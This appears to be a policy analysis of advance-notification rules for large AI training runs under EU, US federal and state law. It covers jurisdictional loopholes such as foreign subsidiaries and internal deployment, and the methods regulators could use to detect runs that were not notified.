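Suppose a model has used 4 × 10^24 FLOP so far and its developer adds 1.5 × 10^24 each month. It will reach the 10^25 threshold in four months. If the law uses a six-month projection, the developer must notify now. If it uses a three-month projection, the developer must notify in a month. But the developer might approve its training budget one month at a time, in which case its only firm plan is to reach 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The word "commits" would then let it postpone notifying until the month in which it crossed the threshold. The law could prevent this by basing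 the projection on the previous quarter's average monthly compute, unless the developer has decided to stop or slow down.

The Commerce proposal handled extensions to already reported runs better than the EU's rules do. It would have required companies to report additions and changes to their earlier information every quarter. If a company had reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and then decided to continue to 6 × 10^26, the bureau would have learned of the extension within about three months. A European provider in the same position probably wouldn't have to send a second notice.

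### The case against early notice

Developers have reasonable objections to reporting plans. Erben and colleagues describe the uncertainty at the infrastructure stage as very high. A company may cancel a run because a smaller model does better than expected or a chip delivery is late. If the law penalises inaccurate forecasts, companies will either delay their notices or report every possibility. A notification law should therefore treat an early notice as an honest estimate that the company can correct or withdraw, and penalise only notices that are late or knowingly false.

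The number of notices depends mainly on the threshold. The Commerce Department expected its rule, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply to at most 15 companies. The European threshold is ten times lower, and Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed it by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Requiring notice of every tentative plan might be manageable under the American threshold but could overwhelm the AI Office under the European one, which is one reason Erben and colleagues would raise it.

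The Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. CCIA calculated that this was 333 hours for each of 15 companies and called it a vast underestimate. Even ten times as many hours would be roughly two full-time employees per company, which is little for a company that spends $100 million on a single run. Most of the hours would presumably have gone into answering the bureau's detailed questions, which companies could answer after a first notice. Under the EU's guidelines, a provider has to submit very little at this stage, mainly the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how it reached that estimate.

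Confidentiality is the more serious concern. A competitor could use the date and size of a future run to estimate when a new model will appear and how capable it might be. The Commerce Department promised to treat reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows disclosure only if the President finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. CCIA wanted the rule to state expressly that reports were exempt from freedom of information requests. It also objected to the department's proposal that companies email their training plans to a government address.

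## Training abroad, on rented foreign compute or for internal use

A developer may know months ahead that a training run will far exceed the compute threshold and still owe no notice because the run is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. For example, a US company could have a foreign subsidiary do the training, or a developer anywhere could keep the finished model off the EU market. Whether either move works depends on the rule's connecting factor, which is the fact that makes the rule apply to a run.

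### Four connecting factors

Lawmakers can base jurisdiction over a training run on where the developer is incorporated, where the chips are located, the nationality of the company that rents them out, or where the developer offers the model.

A rule based on incorporation applies to a company wherever it trains and whatever it does with the model. A US company would still be covered if it rented chips in Brazil or opened a branch there, because a branch is part of the same legal person. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the company may be able to avoid the rule by having a foreign-incorporated subsidiary conduct the training run.

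A rule based on the location of the chips covers anyone who trains in the country, including foreign companies. A developer can avoid the rule by training elsewhere, and may need to move only part of the run. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26. It could do the first 7 × 10^25 in the country, then continue from the last checkpoint abroad. If the rule counts only domestic compute, the developer would not have to notify the regulator. Lawmakers can prevent this by counting all of a model's training compute if any of the training takes place in the country.

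The third kind of rule requires domestic cloud companies to report their customers' large training runs. It can cover chips abroad if a domestic company rents them out, wherever the customer is incorporated. A developer can avoid it by renting from a foreign cloud company or by buying its own chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes oversight duties for cloud companies and would extend them to developers' own data centres, so that a company couldn't avoid them by treating its computing as internal.

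A market-based rule covers every model that a developer offers in the country, no matter where or through which company it trained the model. The developer can avoid the rule only by staying out of that market and losing the customers there. But the rule may not cover a model the developer never sells to anyone.

### One run under all four

Suppose a US company owns a subsidiary incorporated in Canada. The subsidiary rents 40,000 chips in Brazil for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 145 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The parent plans to sell the model in the United States and Europe.

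| Rule | Does it cover the run? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| US rule for companies incorporated in the US | No, if the subsidiary conducts the run | Using a Brazilian branch of the parent instead |
| US rule for chips in the US | No | Doing part of the training in the US, if the rule counts the whole |
| US rule for American cloud companies | Only if an American company rents out the chips | Changing landlords |
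| EU rule for models offered in the EU | Yes | Keeping the model off the EU market |

The answer to the first question depends on who "conducts" the run. If engineers in California write the training code, start the jobs and decide when to stop, the parent is arguably conducting the run, and the subsidiary has only signed the lease. But the company's contracts would suggest that the subsidiary is conducting it, and a regulator would need internal records to show otherwise.

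Lawmakers could avoid that argument by covering any run that a US company conducts "directly or through a company it controls". US sanctions on Iran already extend to foreign companies that Americans own or control. A control test would still leave out a joint venture in which the US company holds 49%, so the rule could also cover a company that directs the training or has a right to the resulting weights.

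A rule can also use several connecting factors and apply when any one of them is present. In the example, a US rule covering controlled subsidiaries and models sold in the United States would cover the run on both grounds. But if other countries did the same, the company might have to notify the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU about one run. Governments could reduce this burden by accepting copies of the same notice. They would still struggle to enforce the duty against a company with no staff, assets or customers in their territory, which is one reason to include sales there among the factors.

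### Whom the American proposals covered

The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports on current and planned training runs. Whether a developer had to report would have depended mainly on its nationality. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the duty fell on "covered U.S. persons". The proposed definition included US citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under US law, along with their foreign branches. It didn't mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

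Under that wording, the US company would have had to report the run if its Brazilian branch conducted it, but not if its Canadian subsidiary did. The bureau could have replied that the parent was conducting the run through its engineers in California. It could even have pointed out that those engineers were covered persons themselves, although it would be strange to expect employees to file reports about their employer's model.

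The proposal's second trigger, for large computing clusters, would not have closed this gap. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), it applied to clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the 40,000 chips in Brazil reach 4 × 10^19, less than half the threshold. They can still complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in five months. A larger cluster would have raised the same question about whether the company acquiring it was a US person.

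#### The cloud proposal of January 2024

Eight months earlier, the department had proposed a rule based on the landlord. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the government when foreign persons used their services to train large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes. ("IaaS", or infrastructure as a service, is the rental of computing power that customers can use as they like.)

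The proposal set no compute threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce would have published the technical criteria later, and that the definition was broad enough to cover all sufficiently large models. The department could therefore have adjusted the criteria as technology changed, but cloud companies couldn't tell from the proposal which customers they would have to report.

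The duty to report could have arisen before training began. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes the department's own example, in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's infrastructure. That transaction would have been reportable if the model met the technical conditions. It is also easier to establish when a contract was signed than when a developer formed an intention to train.

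For the run in Brazil, the Canadian subsidiary falls outside the September proposal because it is foreign, but for the same reason it counts as a foreign customer under the January proposal. If it rents from an American cloud company, that company would have to report the run, but neither proposal would require anyone to report it if the subsidiary rents from a Brazilian company with no American supplier behind it.

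The January proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, so the subsidiary couldn't have avoided it by renting the same American service through a local intermediary. It is less clear whether the proposal covered a cloud company's own Brazilian subsidiary that owns the data centre and sells access to it independently. A new rule could settle this by covering cloud companies that an American company controls.

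The two proposals would have worked better together than alone, but domestic cloud customers would still have been the only ones reporting their own training runs. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies also keep and check records on domestic customers whose computing reaches frontier levels. A US developer and its cloud provider would then have separate obligations for the same run, so a mistake or a narrow reading of the rules by one wouldn't leave the government uninformed.

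Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* traces the January proposal to a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and to Executive Order 14110. The requirement to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. A future administration would need a new order or, more securely, an act of Congress to require the same reports.

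### Remote access and export controls

Export controls, a separate body of law, restrict the shipment of advanced chips to certain countries and buyers. They can require a licence, which is a stronger control than a notice. But a company that rents chips over the internet receives no shipment, so a Chinese developer that can't buy a particular chip may be able to rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

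The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close that gap. The version the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would extend the Commerce Department's export control powers to remote access, so the department could require a licence for some foreign customers to use controlled chips through the cloud.

This would not amount to a notification duty for frontier training. Licensing depends on who the customer is, where it is and which chips it uses, and a licence for computing time need not describe the model the customer will train. The Canadian subsidiary might need no licence at all, because the bill is aimed at access that threatens US national security or foreign policy. Where a licence is required, though, the department could make the applicant state the expected training compute before the run begins.

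### The reach of the state laws

New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, consider this a significant geographic limitation, but the words "in part" make it harder to exploit. A model trained in Texas is covered if the developer offers it to customers in New York. A model used only inside the company may also be covered if some of the engineers who developed it work in Manhattan. To stay outside the Act, a company would have to develop and run the model outside the state and have no users there.

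The weak point of a notification duty would be that it depends on knowing before training which of these things will happen. A company that trains in Brazil with no New York staff may decide only after training to offer the model in New York. Until then, the model has no connection with the state.

California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier developer by the model and the compute used to train it, without mentioning a place. Read literally, the definition would include a Brazilian company that trains a model in Brazil for Brazilian customers. A court would probably require some connection with California before enforcing the law against that company, but the definition gives little guidance on what would be enough. The connection is obvious when a parent company in San Francisco directs its Canadian subsidiary's training run, and less obvious when a foreign developer's only link is a few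 Californian customers.

A notification law that borrowed SB 53's definition should therefore add its own connecting factors. Without them, a foreign developer would have a good reason to contest the duty, and a domestic one would have little warning of when its affiliates are covered.

### How the EU's market test works

The AI Act's market test also applies to foreign companies, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it offers the model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider if another company develops the model on its behalf. In the example, the US parent is therefore the provider if it sells the model in Europe under its own name, even though its Canadian subsidiary trained the model for it on chips in Brazil.

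The market test is weaker before training than after it. The duty to give advance notice covers models that a provider intends to place on the EU market, and the provider may not have chosen its markets when training begins. Suppose a company trains a model from January to May, releases it in the United States in June, and decides in September to offer it in the EU. If it had no earlier plan to do so, it could argue that its duty to notify began in September, four months after training ended.

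That would be hard to believe of a company that already sells other models in Europe. Lawmakers could require such a company to notify the Commission of every run above the threshold unless it declares that it won't offer the model in the EU. The Commission would still learn of the run from the declaration. This rule wouldn't affect a company with no European business, and a company that later decided to offer the model in the EU would have to notify the Commission before launching it there.

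#### When a developer excludes the EU

Another company can bring a model to Europe even after its developer has decided not to. Suppose company A trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and supplies it there to company B. Company B then builds the model into software that it sells in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model enters the EU market when B's software does, and A is normally its provider.

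A can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If A does so and B still sells the software in Germany, B becomes the provider of the model and has the duty to notify.

The exclusion prevents the model from escaping the Act altogether, but it defeats the purpose of early notice. The duty to notify falls on B rather than on the company that trained the model, and B may not have heard of the model until it was finished. The notice has to include an estimate of the training compute, which B may not know either.

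The guidelines also don't specify what A must do beyond stating the exclusion. A could put a clause in its licence and do nothing when customers ignore it. It would be reasonable to recognise the exclusion only if A gives every licensee the model's compute total and acts when it learns of sales in the EU. If A and B belong to the same group, the exclusion should have no effect, because otherwise a parent could train the model, exclude the EU in the licence, and let a subsidiary sell it there.

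### Models that never leave the company

A developer may train a model only for its own staff to use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this internal deployment and notes that it can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an early 2026 estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their best public ones. Most internal use therefore comes before a release, but a market-based duty could miss a model completely if the developer never released it.

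#### Internal use that counts as placing on the market

The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. This applies if the model's work either is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that handles every request European customers send to a chatbot meets the first condition because it is essential to the service. An unreleased model used to screen job applicants in Paris could meet the second because the screening affects the applicants' rights, even though the developer sells nothing.

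By contrast, a model that only summarises staff meetings in California meets neither condition. Recital 97 of the Act excludes purely internal processes like this, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights.

AI research is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper report a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next commercial model. The developer could say that the unreleased model isn't essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves, only more slowly. The Commission could answer that the product in its present form would not exist without the unreleased model. The guidelines don't define "essential", so either reading is possible. The outcome matters because a model that can improve other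 models is among those officials would most want to know about.

#### The argument from system integration

Pistillo offers another way the Act could cover internal models, based on its distinction between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system combines it with other components, such as an interface, tools and access to files. Article 2 covers companies that place models or systems on the market. For systems, it also covers companies that "put them into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union.

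A narrow reading would leave internal models out, since Article 2 doesn't refer to putting a *model* into service. Pistillo answers with another sentence in recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so nearly every important internal model will be part of a system. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

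He is less persuaded by a second argument, that a company's own business use of a model counts as making it available on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. But counting internal use would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as two separate events.

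The integration argument is also limited because recitals help courts interpret the Act but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also contains the exclusion for purely internal processes, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence on integration when a research assistant runs as part of a system but isn't essential to any product. A developer would rely on the exclusion, under which the obligations for models should "in any case" not apply.

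The argument also requires the company to put the system into service in the Union. That condition is probably met if staff in a Dublin office use the system, but probably not if it runs in Brazil and only staff in California use it. Pistillo points out that the Act can also cover a foreign system whose *output* is used in the Union, such as when a company sends its European staff research that an internal system produced. But that provision applies to systems, and recital 97 doesn't say that using the output places the underlying model on the market, so the provision would be a weak basis for requiring notice of the training run.

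#### The exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this should cover models built for studies such as safety experiments, but not a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. The word "sole" supports their reading, so a developer that uses one model for both purposes would have difficulty claiming the exemption.

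Article 2(8) is a bigger problem for advance notice, because it excludes from the Act research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. That seems to cover pretraining. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, listed pretraining among the excluded activities in an early summary of Pistillo's work. A later version says more cautiously that activities before deployment don't in themselves trigger the Act.

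The cautious version fits better with Article 52, whose duty to notify in advance would have almost no effect if Article 2(8) excluded all pretraining. Both provisions can have effect if the duty depends on the model's intended use, so that a developer must give advance notice when training a model for the EU market but not when purely experimenting.

Intended use is much harder to establish for an internal model. Suppose a developer trains one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and says it hasn't decided how to use the model. Even if Pistillo is right about integration, the duty might arise only after training, when the developer connects the model to its internal tools and lets European staff use it. The Commission would have to show that the developer planned this use from the start, and might know nothing about the model.

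#### Internal use under American law

The American state laws address internal use more explicitly, but they don't cover the training that precedes it. Kwon and Casper explain that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, so a developer can argue that a model used by 50 researchers is still being tested. The summaries don't have to include a training run that has only just started.

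Kwon and Casper find a different problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they had released anything. But its ban on deployment by developers who don't comply would apply only when a system left the developer's custody, and officials could not request anything from a developer they didn't know about. A company could therefore keep an internal model for years without receiving a request.

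A notification duty can avoid these difficulties if it applies to the training run, whether or not the model is released. Executive Order 14110 did this for American companies. The EU could do something similar by extending its market test to also cover companies established in the EU and training runs on chips located there. A company that trained a large internal model in France would then have to notify the Commission. A foreign company that trained one abroad would not have to notify it unless the company used the model in Europe. Otherwise, only the country where the company was based or trained the model could easily require notice.

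### Where developers train now

Large developers already train and run models outside their home countries, though for reasons unrelated to notification rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. Chinese developers rent abroad because American export controls limit the chips they can buy at home.

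That rental was small by frontier standards. Assuming eight chips per server and 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the servers could perform about 10^18 operations a second. They would need roughly four months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^26. The rental shows that a developer can move data and staff to rented chips in another country, but not that it can easily move a training run of the size that American laws cover.

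American developers' foreign projects are much larger. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a 230-megawatt site in Norway, intended to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Companies choose such sites for electricity, investment and nearby customers, and may use them to run existing models rather than train new ones.

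### What limits relocation

Moving a frontier training run abroad is difficult mainly because few places have enough chips. Heim and colleagues describe data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are so expensive that many developers rent from a small number of very large companies. Several of the biggest are American. A developer that wanted to avoid both American territory and American companies would have far fewer suppliers, and might have to wait for capacity or accept slower chips.

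Export licences are a further obstacle in some countries, including the United Arab Emirates. The US government can learn from a licence application who will own a cluster and where it will be, but not which models a customer will train on it. Training abroad is also a security risk, because the developer has to keep its model's weights in a foreign building for months, under local law and with local staff nearby.

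A developer can more easily leave its staff at home, because engineers can control a run remotely. This saves money, but the more the subsidiary depends on engineers in California, the stronger the argument that the parent is conducting the run. Giving the subsidiary its own research team would make the legal separation between the two more convincing, but the company would have to move some of its most valuable employees or hire equivalents abroad.

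Losing access to a market is the strongest deterrent, and a developer can't escape it by moving its training abroad. A developer that trains a model in Brazil is still subject to the EU's market test if it sells the model in Europe. The deterrent fails only for models that the developer keeps to itself or sells only outside Europe.

A company that only has to file a notice has little reason to bear these costs. It has more reason if officials can respond to the notice by stopping the run. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in one country could drive AI work to countries with weaker rules, and they consider adoption by several governments essential to their scheme.

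The costs may also be lower than they look, because a large developer often already has foreign subsidiaries and data centre contracts for tax, staffing or commercial reasons. If it was going to train in Brazil anyway, it only needs to change which company signs the lease. Regulators therefore can't rely on the expense of moving abroad to keep developers within a rule that covers foreign branches but omits controlled subsidiaries.

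## How a regulator could find a run that was not notified

When a regulator receives no notice, it can't tell whether a developer is hiding a run or has lawfully arranged its work so that the duty doesn't apply. Detection matters in both cases, because the regulator has to know about separate runs before it can add them together. If four affiliates each put 3 × 10^25 FLOP into one model, a regulator that knows about only one of them sees a run at 30% of a 10^26 threshold and has no reason to ask about the others.

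Erben and colleagues distinguish providers that underreport a model's compute from providers that don't declare the model at all. Six of the methods they review use existing technology. Because a developer would have to notify the regulator before training, it matters how early each method could reveal a run.

| Method | What the regulator needs | Earliest it could reveal a run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two compute estimates | The developer's figures for chips, time, parameters and data | When the developer hands over its figures |
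| Cloud usage records | Billing and technical data from the company renting out the chips | During training |
| Customer identification | The names and owners of large cloud customers | When the customer signs up |
| Register of large clusters | The size, location and owner of each cluster | Before training, but only as a possibility |
| Unexpectedly good performance | Access to the finished model | After training |
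| Whistleblowers | An insider who knows about the run and will report it | At any time |

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

A provider's estimates based on hardware and on parameters typically differ by a factor of about 1.4, and Erben and colleagues put the normal maximum at about 2. They would treat a factor of more than 10 as evidence that the provider had broken the rules.

A regulator should ask for an explanation once the two compute estimates differ by more than a factor of 2, even if the gap is less than tenfold. For example, if the estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the parameters and 4 × 10^25 from the hardware, the gap is a factor of 5. This is well outside the normal range, and only the hardware estimate is above the European threshold.

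The hardware estimate also depends on how much of the chips' peak speed the provider achieved, which is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. If a provider used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second for 25 days, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% and 2.6 × 10^25 at 60%. The regulator therefore needs the percentage that the provider measured during the run, not a typical value.

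A regulator can make a third estimate from electricity use. Suppose the provider's documents report 20 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. That is about 14 million chip-hours, or roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If the provider had declared a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would need to explain the difference.

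The European Commission could make these comparisons under its existing powers. Providers must document the training compute, training time and energy consumption of every general-purpose model, even if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can request these documents, so it could check the providers that report totals just under 10^25 FLOP.

The method is good at finding mistakes, such as a forgotten training stage. It is much weaker against fraud, because a provider can falsify all its figures consistently. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that only access to the hardware would allow direct verification. The method also misses a teacher model that the developer never releases, because the Commission won't request documents for a model it has never heard of.

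### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long so that they can bill for the usage. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. The records give an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used to train one model. For example, 20,000 chips rented for 30 days could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed above.

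The customer may have used that compute for many small experiments, or to run a chatbot. To distinguish these from a large training run, the cloud company has to classify the work using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves, so real ones are probably harder to classify.

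When notifiable training runs are rare, even a classifier with a 5% error rate will mostly flag jobs that are not notifiable. If a cloud company handles 1,000 big jobs in a year and 10 of them are notifiable, the classifier will flag nine or ten of those 10 and about 50 others. A flag is therefore a reason to question the customer, but not enough to accuse it.

Usage records also don't show which checkpoint a run started from. Four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP look the same in these records whether they produced four unrelated models or one model in four stages. Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies generally can't verify such details without seeing the customer's code and data. An authority that wants to add up the runs' compute would have to ask the developer about the model's lineage.

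About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which limits what EU law can require of the companies that run them. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which a provider asks its cloud company for records to prove that it complied. This would help an honest provider support its figures, but it wouldn't help a regulator find a provider that didn't notify it of a run.

The records are also less reliable when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, as is common among leading developers. Both then benefit from under-reporting. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator.

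#### Checking who the customer is

Customer identification would require cloud companies to find out who holds each large account and who ultimately owns it, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. It is the most useful method when a corporate group divides a project among subsidiaries, because the cloud company would learn that accounts in different names have the same parent company.

Customers can falsify many of the details they give cloud companies. But few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, so the companies can investigate each of them thoroughly. Identifying customers won't reveal that partners with no common owner are working together, and it doesn't cover developers that own their chips.

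### Work spread over several cloud companies

A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a reportable amount. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where a customer breaks up a large transaction to avoid an automatic report. The developer's duty stays the same, but the regulator loses an independent source of evidence of a failure to notify.

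One cloud company can fairly easily connect work across its own data centres, but it can't see its competitors' records. Heim and colleagues propose a secure way for cloud companies to exchange information, and warn that sharing details about customers may raise confidentiality and antitrust problems. Some of these problems would be avoided if the companies instead reported to a regulator that combined their records.

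They also want cloud companies to measure how fast a customer uses compute. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for ten days and uses 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European threshold, but at the same rate the customer would have crossed it in another four or five days. An official who saw the rate would know to ask whether the customer continued the work somewhere else.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that a well-chosen threshold would itself deter developers from spreading a training run across several cloud companies. They assumed that lawmakers would set the threshold slightly above the compute used for existing models, and that the next generation would need about ten times as much. A developer would then need more than ten cloud companies to keep each one's share below the threshold. Few companies had that much capacity, so finding enough of them would be hard, and using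 them all without anyone noticing would be even harder.

The deterrent is much weaker for runs just above the threshold, as it is when a developer splits a run into stages. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP between only two cloud companies and keep each share below it.

The argument also relied on the practical difficulty of splitting one run among many sites. More recently, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that developers could use scattered hardware to evade rules that depend on detecting large clusters. To counter this, Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as compute.

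### Finding and monitoring large clusters

A regulator could keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is already public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Lawmakers could require cluster owners to report the rest, as Executive Order 14110 did, and make chip sellers disclose large sales. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but would reserve these intrusive methods for companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

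A register shows who could train a large model, but not whether they have done so. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 10^25 operations in about three days, so its owner could complete more than a hundred training runs a year that reach the European threshold. The register gives officials a list of companies to question, but it omits clusters below the size that owners must report.

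#### Accounting for a cluster's time

Once officials know about a cluster, its operator could show that no large run took place there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes operators keeping a registry of workloads that accounts for most of their chip-hours. A data centre that both sides trust would rerun part of a workload to check its entry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version in which the developer proves what its chips did without disclosing confidential details.

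Suppose a cluster of 20,000 chips can perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the operator accounts for 90% of that capacity, 6.2 × 10^24 operations remain unexplained. That isn't enough to train a model from scratch above the European threshold of 10^25, but it is enough to push a model already trained with 5 × 10^24 operations over it. Two such quarters would leave 1.2 × 10^25 operations unexplained. Officials therefore need to add up the unexplained operations across quarters and ask about any models the developer is still training.

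#### Detecting training from outside

A regulator may not want to rely on the operator's records, but the technical alternatives have limits. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who were trying to deceive them. It also reported that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

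Later research partly fills this gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) claims the best results so far for monitoring that resists evasion. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector that looks for the regular pattern of repeated training steps in a data centre's power use, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm 1% of the time.

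Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising training, and only one worked. At its most effective, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, an operator using this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

A frontier run lasts for weeks, so a detector that needs a day would leave officials plenty of time to act. However, the power data was simulated. The comparison was with a cluster that had declared it was only running finished models, so the results don't show whether the detector could tell training from a climate simulation. A meter also can't show which model the operator is training, so it wouldn't help officials decide whether two runs are for the same model.

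All these techniques require officials to know where the cluster is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources. Monitoring can therefore add to a register of clusters but can't replace it.

### Models that perform too well

Because models generally improve predictably as training compute increases, a regulator could estimate a model's compute from its test results. If a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP but the model performs like others trained with 7 × 10^25, officials have a reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues recommend this method and suggest it could also support spot checks of models that providers report as clearly below the threshold.

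The provider may have better algorithms. Research cited earlier estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an honest provider could match a 27-month-old model with an eighth of its compute. That would explain the whole gap in the example if the regulator used models that old for comparison, so the reference models need to be recent. The regulator should also combine many tests, because compute predicts average performance much better than performance on any single task.

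The method could also reveal that a model was distilled from another, which could lead officials to ask about an unreleased teacher model. But officials would need a finished model to test, so the method can't give them advance notice, and it misses models that the company keeps internal.

#### What outsiders can estimate

Outside researchers can also estimate training compute when they know enough about the model or the hardware. Meta published these details for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a calculation that accounts for the model's design in more detail gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

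Most developers disclose much less. Erben and colleagues describe compute reporting as unusual, and say that DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. When researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the hardware and parameter estimates can differ by a factor of 2. Estimates this precise can show that a model is far above a threshold, but not whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it.

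The same imprecision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether developers are avoiding a threshold. If many were, models would probably cluster just below it, with a gap just above. But if outside estimates could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and the cluster would appear spread across both sides of the European threshold. A convincing study would need the developers' own figures, and would still have to rule out innocent explanations such as similar budgets or chip supplies.

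### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that don't appear in any usage record, such as why the company divided a project or whether it has an unreleased teacher model. Whistleblowing can therefore help a regulator detect every avoidance route, and an employee can report a run before it starts.

The European Commission's AI Office has opened a channel for reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Erben and colleagues want employees of cloud companies to be able to report safely too. The AI Office could make clear that its channel is open to them.

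The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law. The directive defines breaches to include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as unlawful acts. An employee who reports an artificial split may therefore be protected even if the company's lawyers believe the split is legal. But EU law may do little for an engineer in California who is fired for reporting one.

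Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate complaints channel. According to Help Net Security, it covers infringements of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. A company that suspected that a developer had failed to notify might have to complain about the documentation or safety duties instead. The Commission could avoid this problem by expressly accepting complaints about Article 52.

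Regulators cannot count on employees to report a run. Employees may know only their own part of a project, especially if several companies share the work, or may misunderstand what they have seen. A report is most useful when officials can check it against other evidence, such as a cloud company's records.

### Requiring permission before training

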